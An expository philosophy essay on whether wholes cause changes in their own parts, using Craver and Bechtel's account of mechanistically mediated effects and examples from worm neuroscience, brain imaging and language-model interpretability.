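# Interlevel causation and mechanistically mediated effects in top-down experiments

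## Top-down experiments and the parts that respond to them

In a top-down experiment, a researcher makes a whole system do something and records what one or more of its parts do while it does so. Biologists and neuroscientists use such experiments to find out which parts of an organism take part in a given behaviour, and people who study artificial neural networks have adopted the method. In these experiments the whole appears to cause changes in its own parts, which philosophers call downward or top-down causation. Their broader term, interlevel causation, covers causation in either direction between a whole's behaviour and the activity of its components. Philosophers disagree about whether interlevel causation exists.

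The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* backs away when something touches its head, and one of the neurons that respond to the touch is ALML. Craver, Glennan and Povich use this as their running example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*: an experimenter taps the worm's head, records from ALML as the worm reverses, and finds that the neuron fires. *On-chip functional neuroimaging with mechanical stimulation in Caenorhabditis elegans larvae* reports a similar laboratory experiment. Researchers pressed on the front of young worms with a small pressure-driven actuator and measured calcium signals, a stand-in for neural activity, in the ALM neurons (ALML is the left one of the pair). The signals peaked higher at 25 pounds per square inch than at 15. For the behavioural half of the experiment, researchers in *TWISP* touched the front half of freely moving worms with a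 human eyelash, three times at one-minute intervals, and noted whether each worm reversed. Recording the neuron and the reversal together appears to be difficult, since the same team immobilised its worms for calcium imaging, which prevented them from backing away.

In the second experiment, researchers put a person in a brain scanner. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses data from a test that Fedorenko and colleagues devised in 2010 to find the brain's language areas. Participants get English sentences in one condition and strings of made-up words in the other. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, the researchers subtract its activity in the second condition from its activity in the first. If the difference is large, they classify the voxel as selective for language.

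The third repeats the second with a language model in place of the person. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers gave language models grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts, used a statistical test to compare the size of each unit's activity in the two conditions, and kept the one per cent of units whose activity differed most. Their main search covered the outputs of the models' successive layers. A finer search covered the outputs of the attention modules, which consist of smaller parts called attention heads.

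In all these cases, the experimenter seems to change what the whole is doing and see an effect in a part. Backing away makes ALML fire, and reading sentences activates a patch of cortex. But ALML's firing is part of the worm's turning-when-touched, not a further event that comes after it. The report that the worm's behaviour caused its neuron to fire looks like the claim that a relay race caused its own second leg, which nobody would make.

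Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, trace the temptation to posit top-down causation to experiments that have much the same structure as tests for ordinary causes. They propose that sound claims of top-down causation describe mechanistically mediated effects, in which all causal relations hold within a level and constitutive relations link one level to another. The opposing view is that some wholes do make a causal difference to their parts, and that experimenters' claims to this effect can be taken literally. Both positions are hard to state without a few terms from the philosophy of mechanisms.

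### Mechanisms, components and levels

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most writers now accept a deliberately undemanding definition, on which a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they are jointly responsible for some phenomenon. The phenomenon is what the mechanism as a whole does. Philosophers write it as S's ψ-ing, where S is the whole (the worm) and ψ-ing is its behaviour (turning when touched), and they write what a part does as X's φ-ing (ALML's firing). Craver and his co-authors prefer to think of ψ-ing as a process that runs from an input, ψin (the tap on the head), to an output, ψout (the backward movement).

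Craver and colleagues point out that mechanisms are always for something, so there are mechanisms for the various things a worm does but no mechanism of the worm as such. The choice of phenomenon therefore determines which parts are components, meaning parts whose activity contributes to the phenomenon. *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* reports that the hermaphrodite worm has 45 neurons that probably respond to mechanical force, each specialised for stresses at its own place in the body. All 45 are parts of the worm, but far fewer are likely to be components in the mechanism for backing away from a touch on the head. Cell biologists also had to tell components from other parts when they studied how cells make proteins. The number of microsomes in a cell correlated with how much the cell secreted, and the number of mitochondria did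 not. Craver and Bechtel cite this as an early clue that microsomes belonged to the mechanism.

Constitution is the relation between a phenomenon and the component activities that make it up. The philosopher Wesley Salmon separated it from causation in 1984, when he distinguished two sorts of causal explanation. The first cites an earlier cause, such as the rise in temperature that made a balloon expand. The second describes what goes on within the expansion, where the molecules inside the balloon move faster on average and strike the skin with greater force. Most mechanists hold that constitution is not a causal relation, because a cause must be distinct from its effect and a whole is not distinct from its parts.

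Mechanistic levels can be defined in terms of constitution. X's φ-ing lies one level below S's ψ-ing if X is a part of S and its φ-ing is a component in S's ψ-ing. Craver and Bechtel use the eye as an example. The eye turns light into a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. One level down, the lens inverts and focuses the light, and the retina converts it into neural activity. Within the retina, rods and cones change their electrical state. Within a rod, light activates the protein rhodopsin, which starts a chain of reactions that closes sodium channels and shifts the cell's voltage. Each step down explains how an item on the level above works.

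Levels of this kind exist only inside a given mechanism. Confusing them with levels of size is easy and harmful, because things of different sizes plainly do act on each other. A virus can infect an elephant, but the infection crosses no mechanistic level, because the virus is not a component in anything the elephant does. Nor do mechanistic levels correspond to the sciences, with physics at the bottom and economics at the top. Cocaine affects cells, people and societies without being a part of any of them in the relevant sense. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of a considerable danger of equivocation here, and much loose talk of top-down causation does equivocate in this way. There is nothing puzzling about a stressful job raising someone's cortisol, even though the job is large and social and the cortisol is small and chemical.

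The same rule applies to the tap on the worm's head, which starts the process, and the backward movement, which ends it. Both lie outside the mechanism, so on the account of Craver and colleagues, neither is at a higher or lower level than ALML's firing. So a tap can cause the neuron to fire without any causation between levels.

Some philosophers find this notion of level too thin to be useful. James DiFrisco objects that it means only that particular things are parts of other particular things. That may well be a fair complaint if one wants a notion of level that is useful throughout biology. It matters less for downward causation, because the puzzle there comes from parthood alone. It is odd to say that a whole acts on something it contains.

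### Intervening from above and from below

Experimenters look for components by changing one thing and watching another. The philosopher James Woodward has described the conditions such a change must meet to reveal a cause. Roughly, he holds that X causes Y if one could change Y by intervening on X, where an intervention on X is a manipulation that can affect Y only through X.

The restriction is needed in cases like that of the barometer. Low air pressure both lowers the reading and brings on the storm, so readings predict storms, but moving the needle at random does not affect the weather. Let X be the reading and Y the storm. Then P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y), where "do", the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, means that something outside the system has set the value of X. Deliberate manipulation is not enough to establish causation, either.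 Suppose that a doctor hands out a useless drug and the patients recover because the treatment itself has a placebo effect. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery, and the doctor controls who takes it, but it does not cause recovery, because the manipulation affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward lays down four conditions for an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

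- I alone fixes the value of X, and cuts X off from its usual causes.
- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A natural process that meets the conditions counts as an intervention, even if no human is involved. The phrase "with respect to Y" matters because the same manipulation can be an intervention on X with respect to one variable but not with respect to another. It is far from obvious that anyone can intervene on a worm's turning with respect to a neural event that is part of that turning.

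Bottom-up experiments start with an intervention on a part. In the inhibitory kind, the experimenter destroys or silences ALML, taps the worm's head, and sees whether it still backs away. In the excitatory kind, the experimenter delivers current to ALML and sees whether the worm backs away without a tap. Many experiments are neither bottom-up nor top-down. *TWISP* stimulated single neurons with half-second laser pulses and recorded from neurons across the rest of the brain, which tests how one part affects other parts, not how parts relate to a whole.

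A top-down experiment by itself shows that the part's activity changes when the system does its work, but not whether the system needs that activity. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate a related mistake about recordings with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Bottom-up results are also insufficient by themselves. A worm deprived of oxygen will stop backing away from taps, though oxygen is more naturally a background condition than a component in the mechanism. Craver's original test for components, mutual manipulability, therefore required evidence from both directions. Its successor, matched interlevel experiments, also requires the activity recorded in the top-down experiment to be of the same kind and range as the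 activity manipulated in the bottom-up one.

### What there is to record in a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a block called the MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes scores for that token and the ones before it, and draws more from those with high scores. The MLP works on each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to the lists, which researchers call the residual stream, and the updated lists go on to the next layer. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

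Weights are the numbers that a network's layers use to transform their inputs. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they then stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the results of the computation on a particular input, so they vary with the prompt. Recording an attention head means storing its activations. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also distinguish a network's architecture from the structure that emerges in training. Programmers fix the architecture in advance, including the number of layers and the way the units connect. Attention heads are part of this design, but what a head contributes to any given behaviour depends on what training has done to the weights.

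A transformer produces text one token at a time. A sampling procedure picks a token using the model's probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each new token is an output of one run and part of the input to the next.

Researchers can run experiments in both directions here, often within a single procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on a clean input and on a corrupted one and stores a chosen component's activation from each run. So far the experiment is top-down, since the researcher has varied the input and recorded a part. The researcher then does a bottom-up experiment by inserting the activation from one run into the other, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. In older work on the small language model GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues combined steps of this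 kind to study how the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They identified 26 attention heads, in 7 groups, as components of the mechanism for this behaviour. The remaining heads are also parts of the model but, on their analysis, not components of this mechanism.

Unlike a worm physiologist, an experimenter working on a neural network can record every activation exactly and repeat a run with one number changed and everything upstream of it untouched. If the claim that wholes act on their parts can be tested cleanly, a neural network is a good place to do it.

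### Neural networks as mechanisms

All this assumes that a neural network can be treated as a mechanism in the philosophers' sense. Several philosophers have argued that it can. Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by taking apart their functional organisation, because programmers specify the architecture but not the organisation that training produces. Millière and Buckner bring in Woodward's interventionism and argue that calling a language model a next-token predictor, or a long series of matrix multiplications, redescribes what it does without explaining the causal structure. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), arguing that the explanations interpretability researchers want already are mechanistic explanations of the sort Craver and Bechtel describe. *A Mechanistic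 Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) likewise characterises deep networks in terms of entities and activities, and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) adopts the same vocabulary via brain research.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what networks do by their internal workings, began with vision models, while researchers on language processing pursued similar aims, mostly unaware of that work. The survey describes networks as complex systems composed of many mechanisms and compares them to the brain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes causal-mechanistic explanation in its definition of the field. However, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the community still shares no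 formal definition of a mechanistic description and relies heavily on human judgement.

Researchers disagree about what the parts are. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts, early work used individual neurons as the units of explanation. Researchers later turned to circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as components that interact across layers to produce a behaviour. They then turned to circuits built from features, which are patterns of activity that a second, specially trained network identifies. The number of features and how fine-grained they are depend on the settings the experimenter chooses. Williams and colleagues do not consider this a problem, since mechanisms contain other mechanisms and different purposes call for different decompositions.

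They are probably right about explanation in general, but the choice of parts affects any claim about causation between a network and its components. The architecture defines an attention head as a part of the model. Whether a learned feature is also a part, and where one feature ends and the next begins, depends partly on the method used to find it. Any claim that the model's behaviour changed that feature therefore depends partly on that method too.

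## Why a whole is said not to cause changes in its own parts

Craver and Bechtel accept that wholes can be causes. They assume that a mechanism affects and responds to other things in ways none of its parts could alone, and they point out that engineers make new devices by rearranging old parts. But they hold that a whole's activity neither causes nor results from the activity of its own components. They give four arguments, each starting from a common belief about causation that the relation between a whole and its components seems to violate.

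### Causes that contain their effects

According to transmission theories, a cause passes something on to its effect. Salmon took this to be a mark, such as a scratch on a moving ball, while Phil Dowe takes it to be a conserved quantity, such as energy or electric charge. If all causes work this way, a cause and its effect must be things whose paths through space and time can meet. A worm and its ALML neuron never meet, because the neuron's path lies inside the worm's from start to finish. Nothing can pass between them either, because any charge or mark on the neuron is already on the worm.

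Craver and Bechtel admit that few philosophers hold such theories. They bring them in because people so often describe causation as glue, cement or string, which is weak support for a premise. Dowe also intends his theory to cover only physical causation, not higher-level causation, so it can hardly settle whether an organism's behaviour affects its cells.

The premise that causes must be distinct from their effects has much wider support. David Lewis required cause and effect to be distinct events, meaning that they do not overlap and neither implies the other. On his view, saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say its first half. Craver and Bechtel apply the same reasoning to the eye. Rhodopsin's change in shape causes the rod cell's electrical signal. The change is also a stage in the conversion of light into that signal, and scientists do not call it a cause of the conversion.

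Craver and colleagues use the action potential, the brief spike in voltage by which a neuron signals, to argue that a whole and its parts do not cause each other. The action potential does not cause its rising phase, because the rising phase is part of it. The rising phase causes the voltage to peak and fall, but it cannot cause the whole action potential without causing itself, since the whole includes it.

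Lewis needed this requirement because, on his analysis, C causes E if, roughly, E would not have happened without C. If a speaker had not said the first half of a sentence, she would not have said the whole sentence, so without the requirement the first half would count as a cause of the whole. Any theory that infers causation from what changes with what, including Woodward's, has the same problem. Woodward remarks that in such cases nobody can set the value of the supposed cause independently of the value of the supposed effect. Craver and colleagues agree, but they think the deeper reason is that one is a part of the other.

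Craver and Bechtel think that defenders of interlevel causation often mistake constitution for causation. The philosopher Patricia Churchland found the same mistake in the *Betty Crocker Cookbook*. The cookbook correctly explains that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food, but then adds that the molecules rub against one another and generate heat through friction. This second step is wrong because the heat of the food just is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so once they are moving faster, nothing else has to happen for the food to be hot.

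The comparison fits best for a whole and its parts at a single moment. But a worm's reversal takes time, and its earlier stages cause its later ones. Someone who says that the reversal affected a neuron may be making the same mistake as the cookbook, or may mean that an earlier stage of the reversal affected it.

### Simultaneous influence and two-way dependence

Jaegwon Kim argued that it would be circular for a whole and its part to affect each other at the same time. Suppose that a part X can affect things at time t only if it has a certain property P at t. Suppose also that if something causes X to acquire P at t, X does not have P until that cause has acted. Now let X's acquiring P at t cause the whole, S, to ψ at t, and let S's ψ-ing at t cause X to acquire P at t. X cannot make S ψ until it has P, but it does not have P until S ψs, so neither can happen.

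Craver and Bechtel argue that saying influence between levels takes time would remove some of the worry but lead to another, about asymmetry. With ordinary causes, one cannot generally alter the cause by changing the effect. The length of a shadow does not determine the height of the sun, and the skin spots caused by a virus do not cause the infection. In experiments on mechanisms, by contrast, top-down and bottom-up interventions can both succeed on the same component.

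The asymmetry argument requires that components act as they do because the whole acts as it does, which is the claim in dispute. In Craver and Bechtel's wording, components act as they do because of factors acting on the mechanism, and mechanisms act as they do because of their components' activities. The factors acting on the mechanism are inputs, such as a tap on the worm's head, rather than the behaviour of the whole, so these are not two directions of one relation.

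Constitution explains the two-way results well. If the whole's activity consists of the organised activities of its parts, a change in a part is already a change in the whole, and a change in the whole is already a change in at least one part, so neither change has to cause the other. Much of the case against interlevel causation rests on this explanation, because Craver and Bechtel write that "none of these arguments is decisive". They allow that someone could adopt a looser notion of causation that avoids all four arguments, or could deny that there is a single notion of causation to judge by. They claim only that interlevel causation conflicts with many central ideas about causes, and that there is no need to accept the conflict when constitution explains the same results.

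### Events with dates

Craver and Bechtel deliberately leave open whether causes are properties, events, processes or activities. Krickel, in *Making Sense of Interlevel Causation in Mechanisms from a Metaphysical Perspective*, argues that the choice matters. She reconstructs their reasoning in ten steps and finds a gap. Craver's definition of a component requires X to be a part of S, which is a relation between two objects, such as a neuron and a worm, but the conclusion is about what the two objects do. In Krickel's example, she walks from nine to ten in the morning and her stomach digests from two to three in the afternoon. Her stomach is a part of her, but the digesting is not a part of the walk, and the two events are wholly distinct. So one object being part of another does not prevent their activities from being cause and effect, as when runners wear out their own knees.

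To close the gap, Krickel compares activities with activities. She treats each one as something an object does over a stretch of time, and pictures it as a tube running through space and time. Slicing the tube lengthwise gives a spatial part, which is what some part of the object does during that time. Cutting across it gives a temporal part, which is what the whole object does during a shorter period. A component's activity is a spatial part of the phenomenon, so the two overlap in space and time. Krickel agrees with Craver and Bechtel that they therefore cannot be cause and effect.

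She disagrees with them about temporal parts. One of her examples is a mouse in the Morris water maze, a pool where the animal has to find a platform hidden under the surface. Suppose the mouse swims for 60 seconds and turns left at 20 seconds, and activity in its hippocampus, which maps its surroundings, changes a second later. The whole swim, ψ[0, 60], contains the change in the hippocampus, φ[21, 22], so it cannot cause that change. But the first 20 seconds of the swim, ψ[0, 20], are over before the change begins, so the requirement that cause and effect be distinct does not rule them out as the cause. In general, a stage ψ[a, b] can cause a component's activity φ[c, d] if b comes before c.

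Whether this is interlevel causation depends on how one defines levels. Craver defines them so that a component's activity is one level below the phenomenon. Krickel adds that it is also below every temporal part of the phenomenon, including those during which the component does nothing relevant. She argues that the phenomenon just is its temporal parts in order, so whatever lies below the phenomenon must lie below each of them. This does not follow, just as a chapter's being shorter than its book does not make it shorter than every paragraph in the book.

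Her other argument is better. Components are often active at only one stage of a phenomenon. If levels held only between simultaneous activities, a biologist might have to accept the unwelcome conclusion that the second half of long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons) was at a lower level than the hippocampus's mapping, but the first half was not.

The revised definition leads to a different conclusion about one of Craver and Bechtel's own cases, a general who dies of a heart attack. If her dying begins when her heart starts to fail, the heart's failure is part of the dying and cannot cause it. If "death" refers only to the last stage of the dying, the heart's failure comes earlier and can cause that stage in the ordinary way. Krickel considers this literal reading simpler than Craver and Bechtel's, because it uses only causation, while theirs combines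 causation with constitution. It is only slightly simpler, since she also needs constitution to define a component.

Kim's circle arises only if the upward and downward influences are simultaneous, so placing them at different times removes it. If X's activity affects S at a later time, and S then affects X later still, the result is a sequence. Craver and colleagues already hold that feedback should be understood in this way. The asymmetry argument fails for the same reason. A thermostat affects the temperature of a room and the temperature affects the thermostat, but each influence occurs at a particular time and runs one way. The transmission argument applies to fewer cases, because an earlier stage of an organism's activity can pass energy or charge to a later event in one of its cells.

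The requirement that a cause be distinct from its effect still applies when events are dated, because a process still overlaps with its own parts. The whole swim includes the change in the hippocampus, however precisely both are timed. The requirement therefore rules out a process causing an event inside itself, but it does not rule out an organism's earlier behaviour causing later changes in its organs. Craver and Bechtel could agree with Krickel about every dated cause in the maze and disagree only about whether to call some of them interlevel. Dating events also does not answer Kim's exclusion argument, which holds that an event's physical causes leave no role for a higher-level cause.

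### Relations besides constitution

In *The Philosopher's Error*, Amin notes that both supporters and critics of mechanistic levels regard it as incoherent for a whole to cause changes in its own parts. Amin is not persuaded by this agreement, and argues that constitution is not the only relation between a whole and its parts. A whole might also limit what its parts do, as banks limit the course of a river. The philosopher Lauren Ross has argued that some limits of this kind are causes, since changing the banks changes the flow. Amin adds that such causes need not be distinct from what they affect, come before it, or act in only one direction, and the case against interlevel causation relies on causes having these features.

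Amin's example is the structural connectome, the brain's network of physical connections. Weninger and colleagues (2022) estimated the minimum energy needed to move a brain from one pattern of activity to another. They did this for patterns carrying low, intermediate and high amounts of information, counting rarer patterns as carrying more. They compared a model of the brain's actual wiring with a randomised network that kept some of its overall statistics, such as how many connections each region had. All three kinds of transition needed less energy with the actual wiring, which was especially well suited to reaching the patterns that carry the most information. Amin concludes that the connectome, as a higher-level entity, influences the mechanisms below it.

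The general claim is true, since any whole has relations other than constitution, but the example does not show that one of them is causation from a whole to its own parts. On Ross's account, such a limit is external to the process it limits, and so Amin describes the connectome as external to the patterns of activity. But if it is external to them, they are not parts of it. The wiring consists of nerve fibres and their connections, and patterns of activity happen in it. Existing wiring can affect a later change of activity without violating distinctness, much as the shape of a road affects the traffic on it. The experiment also compares two models rather than a brain before and after a change to its wiring, so even the causal claim is an inference from the models.

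### Romero's inconsistent triad

The case against interlevel causation also conflicts with the theory that many of its supporters use to explain experiments. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, presents the conflict as an inconsistent triad, three claims that cannot all be true:

- Woodward's theory of causation: if an intervention on one variable with respect to another changes the second, the first causes the second.
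- Craver's mutual manipulability account: a part is a component if an intervention on its activity changes the whole's behaviour and an intervention on the whole's behaviour changes its activity.
- The ban: no component's activity causes, or results from, the behaviour of the whole to which it contributes.

If ALML passes Craver's test, it is a component in the worm's turning. Under Woodward's theory, the interventions used in the test also show that the turning causes the firing and that the firing causes the turning. The ban rules out both claims. So one successful test produces a contradiction, provided that its interventions meet Woodward's strict definition.

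Romero denies that they are, and concludes that the inconsistency is only apparent. On his reading, an experimenter who changes the whole's behaviour makes a fat-handed intervention, one that changes a component at the same time rather than only through the whole. He keeps Woodward's theory and the ban, but gives up the claim that mutual manipulability involves strict interventions. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter agree that such interventions are fat-handed, and they regard Craver's original account as incoherent. Craver and his co-authors also keep the ban, and have replaced mutual manipulability with matched interlevel experiments. According to *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, this change has a serious drawback, because it replaces Craver's wholes and parts with sequences of causes and so turns constitution into a kind of causal mediation.

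Others would rather loosen the ban. In *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014), Totte Harinen argues that philosophers should extend the notion of an ideal intervention, and that an important subset of interlevel relations then turn out to be causal. This adjusts Woodward's theory and gives up part of the ban. Bert Leuridan argued in 2012 that Craver's account threatens to make components causally relevant to the wholes they belong to, contrary to what Craver and Bechtel intended. Krickel reads Leuridan as welcoming causation between levels. She loosens the ban only for stages that do not overlap with the component's activity. She also doubts that the triad could settle the matter, because Woodward's theory is not a theory of what causation ultimately is. If nobody can make a strict intervention on a whole with respect to its part, it may follow only that experiments cannot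 establish the causal relation, not that the relation does not exist.

Mutual manipulability is the easiest of the three claims to revise. It began as a way to find components, and experimenters can keep finding them with the same experiments even if philosophers redescribe what those experiments manipulate. Accepting Leuridan's conclusion for a whole and a part that overlap would require explaining how an event can be among the causes of a process that already includes it, and Woodward's theory does not help explain this.

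### Causation within a level

Craver and Bechtel hold that all causation is intralevel. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, objects that they have no workable account of what puts two things at the same level. Craver's partial answer is that two things can be at the same level only if they are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other. Eronen tests this on the eye, where rods and cones contain the same type of ion channel, doing the same job. A channel in a rod and a channel in a cone are subcomponents of different components, and on Craver and Bechtel's account there is no sense in which they are at the same level or at different levels.

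A more serious problem is that subcomponents of this kind affect each other. When a rod cell signals to the next cell, small sacs in the rod release glutamate molecules, which attach to binding sites on the next cell's receptors. The glutamate molecules are subcomponents of the sacs, and the binding sites are subcomponents of the receptors, so they are not at the same level. If causation required a shared level, this interaction would be impossible.

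Two possible definitions of "same level" have implausible results. The first puts things at the same level if they are direct components of a mechanism, rather than components of one of its components. This would put a sodium ion at the same level as the whole light-catching segment of a rod cell, though Eronen estimates that they differ in size by a factor of at least ten million. Krickel's definition puts two activities at the same level if one is a temporal part of the other or both are temporal parts of a third. This is worse, because temporal parts of one activity must involve the same object, so two neurons that signal to each other would never be at the same level.

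Craver told Eronen in correspondence that he no longer thinks a criterion for being at the same level is necessary, only one for being at different levels. Eronen doubts that it makes sense to speak of levels at all without a same-level criterion. He proposes to replace levels with composition, which relates wholes to their parts, and scale, which includes size and speed.

Eronen's objection counts against the word "intralevel", but he still denies that a whole causes changes in its own parts, for example that a retina as a whole causes one of its rods to fire. He considers composition a non-causal kind of dependence. Craver and Bechtel can accept most of his criticism if they stop requiring causes and effects to share a level and require only that neither contains the other. That condition allows causation between glutamate and its binding site but not between a retina and one of its rods.

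## How claims of top-down causation are translated into mediated effects

Craver and Bechtel interpret any acceptable claim that a whole affected one of its parts, or a part its whole, as a claim about a mechanistically mediated effect, their hybrid of causation within levels and constitution between them. Someone who makes such a claim should be able to replace it with at least two others, one about what caused what and one about what makes up what. Craver and Bechtel regard claims that can't be restated this way as suspect. Given Eronen's objections, "within a level" can mean little more than that neither the cause nor the effect contains the other, but the cases below need no more than that.

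### The procedure

Craver and Bechtel explain their strategy mainly through examples. Suppose someone claims that S's ψ-ing caused its component X to φ. The translation then has three steps:

1. Find where the change begins. It may begin with something outside S that acts on it, or with a component of S whose activity changes first.
2. Trace the causes from that point to X's φ-ing, going from component to component and never citing S's ψ-ing as a cause.
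3. Add that the activities of these components, organised as they are, make up S's ψ-ing or part of it.

The claim that backing away made the worm's ALML neuron fire is translated into two claims, that a tap on the head caused ALML to fire and that ALML's firing is part of the worm's backing away when touched. The cause in this translation is the tap, which is outside the mechanism.

To translate a bottom-up claim, one traces how a component's activity affects other components until those effects produce a condition that constitutes the state of the whole. The causal chain stops there because the whole is in that state once the condition holds.

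Kistler (2025) describes a more systematic way to reach such a description. Researchers first build separate causal models from variables they can change or measure at a particular level. They then use what they know about each variable, and about where and when things happen, to merge these models into one that contains both causal and constitutive relations.

### A virus and a heart attack

A virus that kills a general is not a component in any of her mechanisms, so the claim that it killed her describes an ordinary cause and needs no translation. Craver and Bechtel consider why anyone might find it puzzling that something so small can kill something so large. The puzzlement might come from assuming that causes must resemble their effects, but matches do not resemble fires. It might also come from assuming that only the smallest parts of things really interact, but that would rule out all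 higher-level causes, not just those that cross levels.

Explaining how the virus killed her involves constitution as well as causation. The virus enters through a mucous membrane and takes over cells, which make copies of it that take over other cells. Her immune system responds, she develops symptoms, and eventually her body reaches a fatal condition. Every step up to that condition is causal, but the condition constitutes her death rather than causing it.

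A heart attack is different because the heart is a component in the general's circulatory system, so "The heart attack killed her" looks like a case of a part acting on its whole. In Craver and Bechtel's translation, her heart stops pumping, and her other tissues stop working because they no longer get oxygen and nutrients. The heart causally affects the other tissues, but her death is not a further effect, because being dead consists in enough of her physiology having failed.

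### Ignatius's hot dogs

In the simplest top-down case, Ignatius pushes a cart full of hot dogs to a street corner, and the hot dogs and all their molecules move with it. Craver and Bechtel find it strained to say that the cart's movement caused the hot dogs to move, because moving the full cart already includes moving its contents. The cause is Ignatius, who is not part of the cart, and the rest of the explanation is that the cart contained the hot dogs. They call the case deviant because the hot dogs do nothing to make the cart move. The philosopher Lindley Darden gave them a biological counterpart. When a cell divides, structures called centrosomes pull the chromosomes apart, and the genes move with the chromosomes.

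Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, uses a similar example. Someone who pushes a cart of groceries also pushes the groceries, and someone who reaches in and pushes a jug of milk moves the whole cart. He argues that neither push splits into two causal paths, one to the cart and one to the groceries.

The hot dog case does contain a causal relation between parts, though, because the cart's walls push the hot dogs along. Craver and Bechtel acknowledge this when they say that one would have to look at the walls to explain why the hot dogs moved with the cart when neutrinos inside it might not have. The relation is easy to miss because "the cart" can mean either the container alone or the container with the hot dogs in it. "The cart moved the hot dogs" is true of the container but false of the full cart, which includes the hot dogs and so cannot cause their motion by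 moving.

### Hal's tennis match

Craver and Bechtel think the appeal to top-down causation is most compelling in cases like this one. Hal walks onto a tennis court and serves, and his muscle cells soon take up more glucose from his blood and begin to break it down. Unlike the hot dogs, the cells change what they are doing, and the natural explanation is that Hal has started to play tennis.

Muscle cells get their energy from ATP, a molecule that releases energy when it loses a phosphate group and becomes ADP. Nerve signals make Hal's muscles contract, which uses up ATP and leaves more ADP. The ADP can then accept phosphates from a compound formed late in glycolysis, the series of reactions that breaks glucose down. This lets the earlier reactions proceed, until another glucose molecule takes a phosphate from ATP and enters the series. The causal chain is therefore:

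nerve signals → muscle contraction, which uses ATP → more ADP → faster glycolysis → more glucose used

The translation combines this chain with a claim about constitution. Hal's playing tennis consists partly of activity at his neuromuscular junctions, where nerves meet muscles. This activity causes changes in other components, including those that process glucose. All the causation is between components. The playing doesn't cause the junction activity or the glucose use, because both are part of the playing.

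That reasoning applies to the match as a whole. "Started to play" could instead refer to the first serve, which ends before some of the extra glucose use begins. Krickel's point about dated stages then applies, and the serve can be a cause of that later use. Craver and Bechtel's two claims would still be true, since the serve also consists partly of activity at the junctions. The remaining dispute is whether to add a third claim, that the serve itself was a cause.

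Craver and Bechtel mention that tennis also changes Hal's cells in the long term. A change that begins after a match is not part of that match, so the whole match can cause it without violating their requirement that causes be distinct from their effects.

### The lost sled

The last case comes from the film *Citizen Kane*. A boy's mother gives him a sled, and he later loses both her and the sled at once. As an old man, he remembers the sled at the moment of his death. The loss seems to have left a lasting trace in his neurons and their molecules.

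Craver and Bechtel sketch how this might have happened, assuming that neuroscientists are broadly right about memory. What the boy saw, heard and felt produced activity across several regions of his cortex. This activity changed the strength of connections in his hippocampus. Each time the hippocampus became active again, perhaps during sleep, it reactivated the original pattern in the cortex, and over time this strengthened the connections there that preserve the memory. The first causal step runs from an event outside the boy to his nervous system, and the later ones run between components of his memory system.

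The start of the change is harder to identify here than in Hal's case, because the boy's eyes and ears respond to light and sound, and he could have had much the same sensations on a day when he lost nothing. Craver and Bechtel answer that his cortex must be organised so that it can respond to things as abstract as his relationship to his mother, and that the memory mechanism as a whole responds to the new situation. This fits their view that wholes respond to things in ways their parts could not alone, but it means the translation still includes a higher-level cause, the loss, acting on a higher-level system.

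Some philosophers will reject the whole sketch because they deny that any causal mechanism could fully explain what a memory means to someone. Craver and Bechtel reply that these philosophers must then deny that the meaning is at a higher mechanistic level than the neurons, so the question of causation between mechanistic levels does not arise for them.

### Whether anything is lost

Craver and Bechtel claim that their translation captures intelligible interlevel claims "without remainder", but it may leave out a generalisation. Hal can start a match by serving or by returning a serve, and with either hand. Each start involves different nerve signals to different muscles, but his cells use more glucose every time. A translation that cites the signals from one match explains the rise in glucose use in that match, but not why the rise would still have happened if he had started with a different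 stroke. "He started to play tennis" covers all these starts.

In Hal's case, a generalisation about components can fill the gap. All the beginnings make his muscles turn ATP into ADP faster, and whatever does that will tend to make the cells use more glucose. This generalisation is better than the one about tennis because it also covers running and digging. But it can fill the gap only because all the beginnings cause the same chemical change. People can learn of a loss from a letter, a voice or an empty room, and researchers may find nothing common to these at the level of neurons. If so, only a description at the level of the person would capture the pattern.

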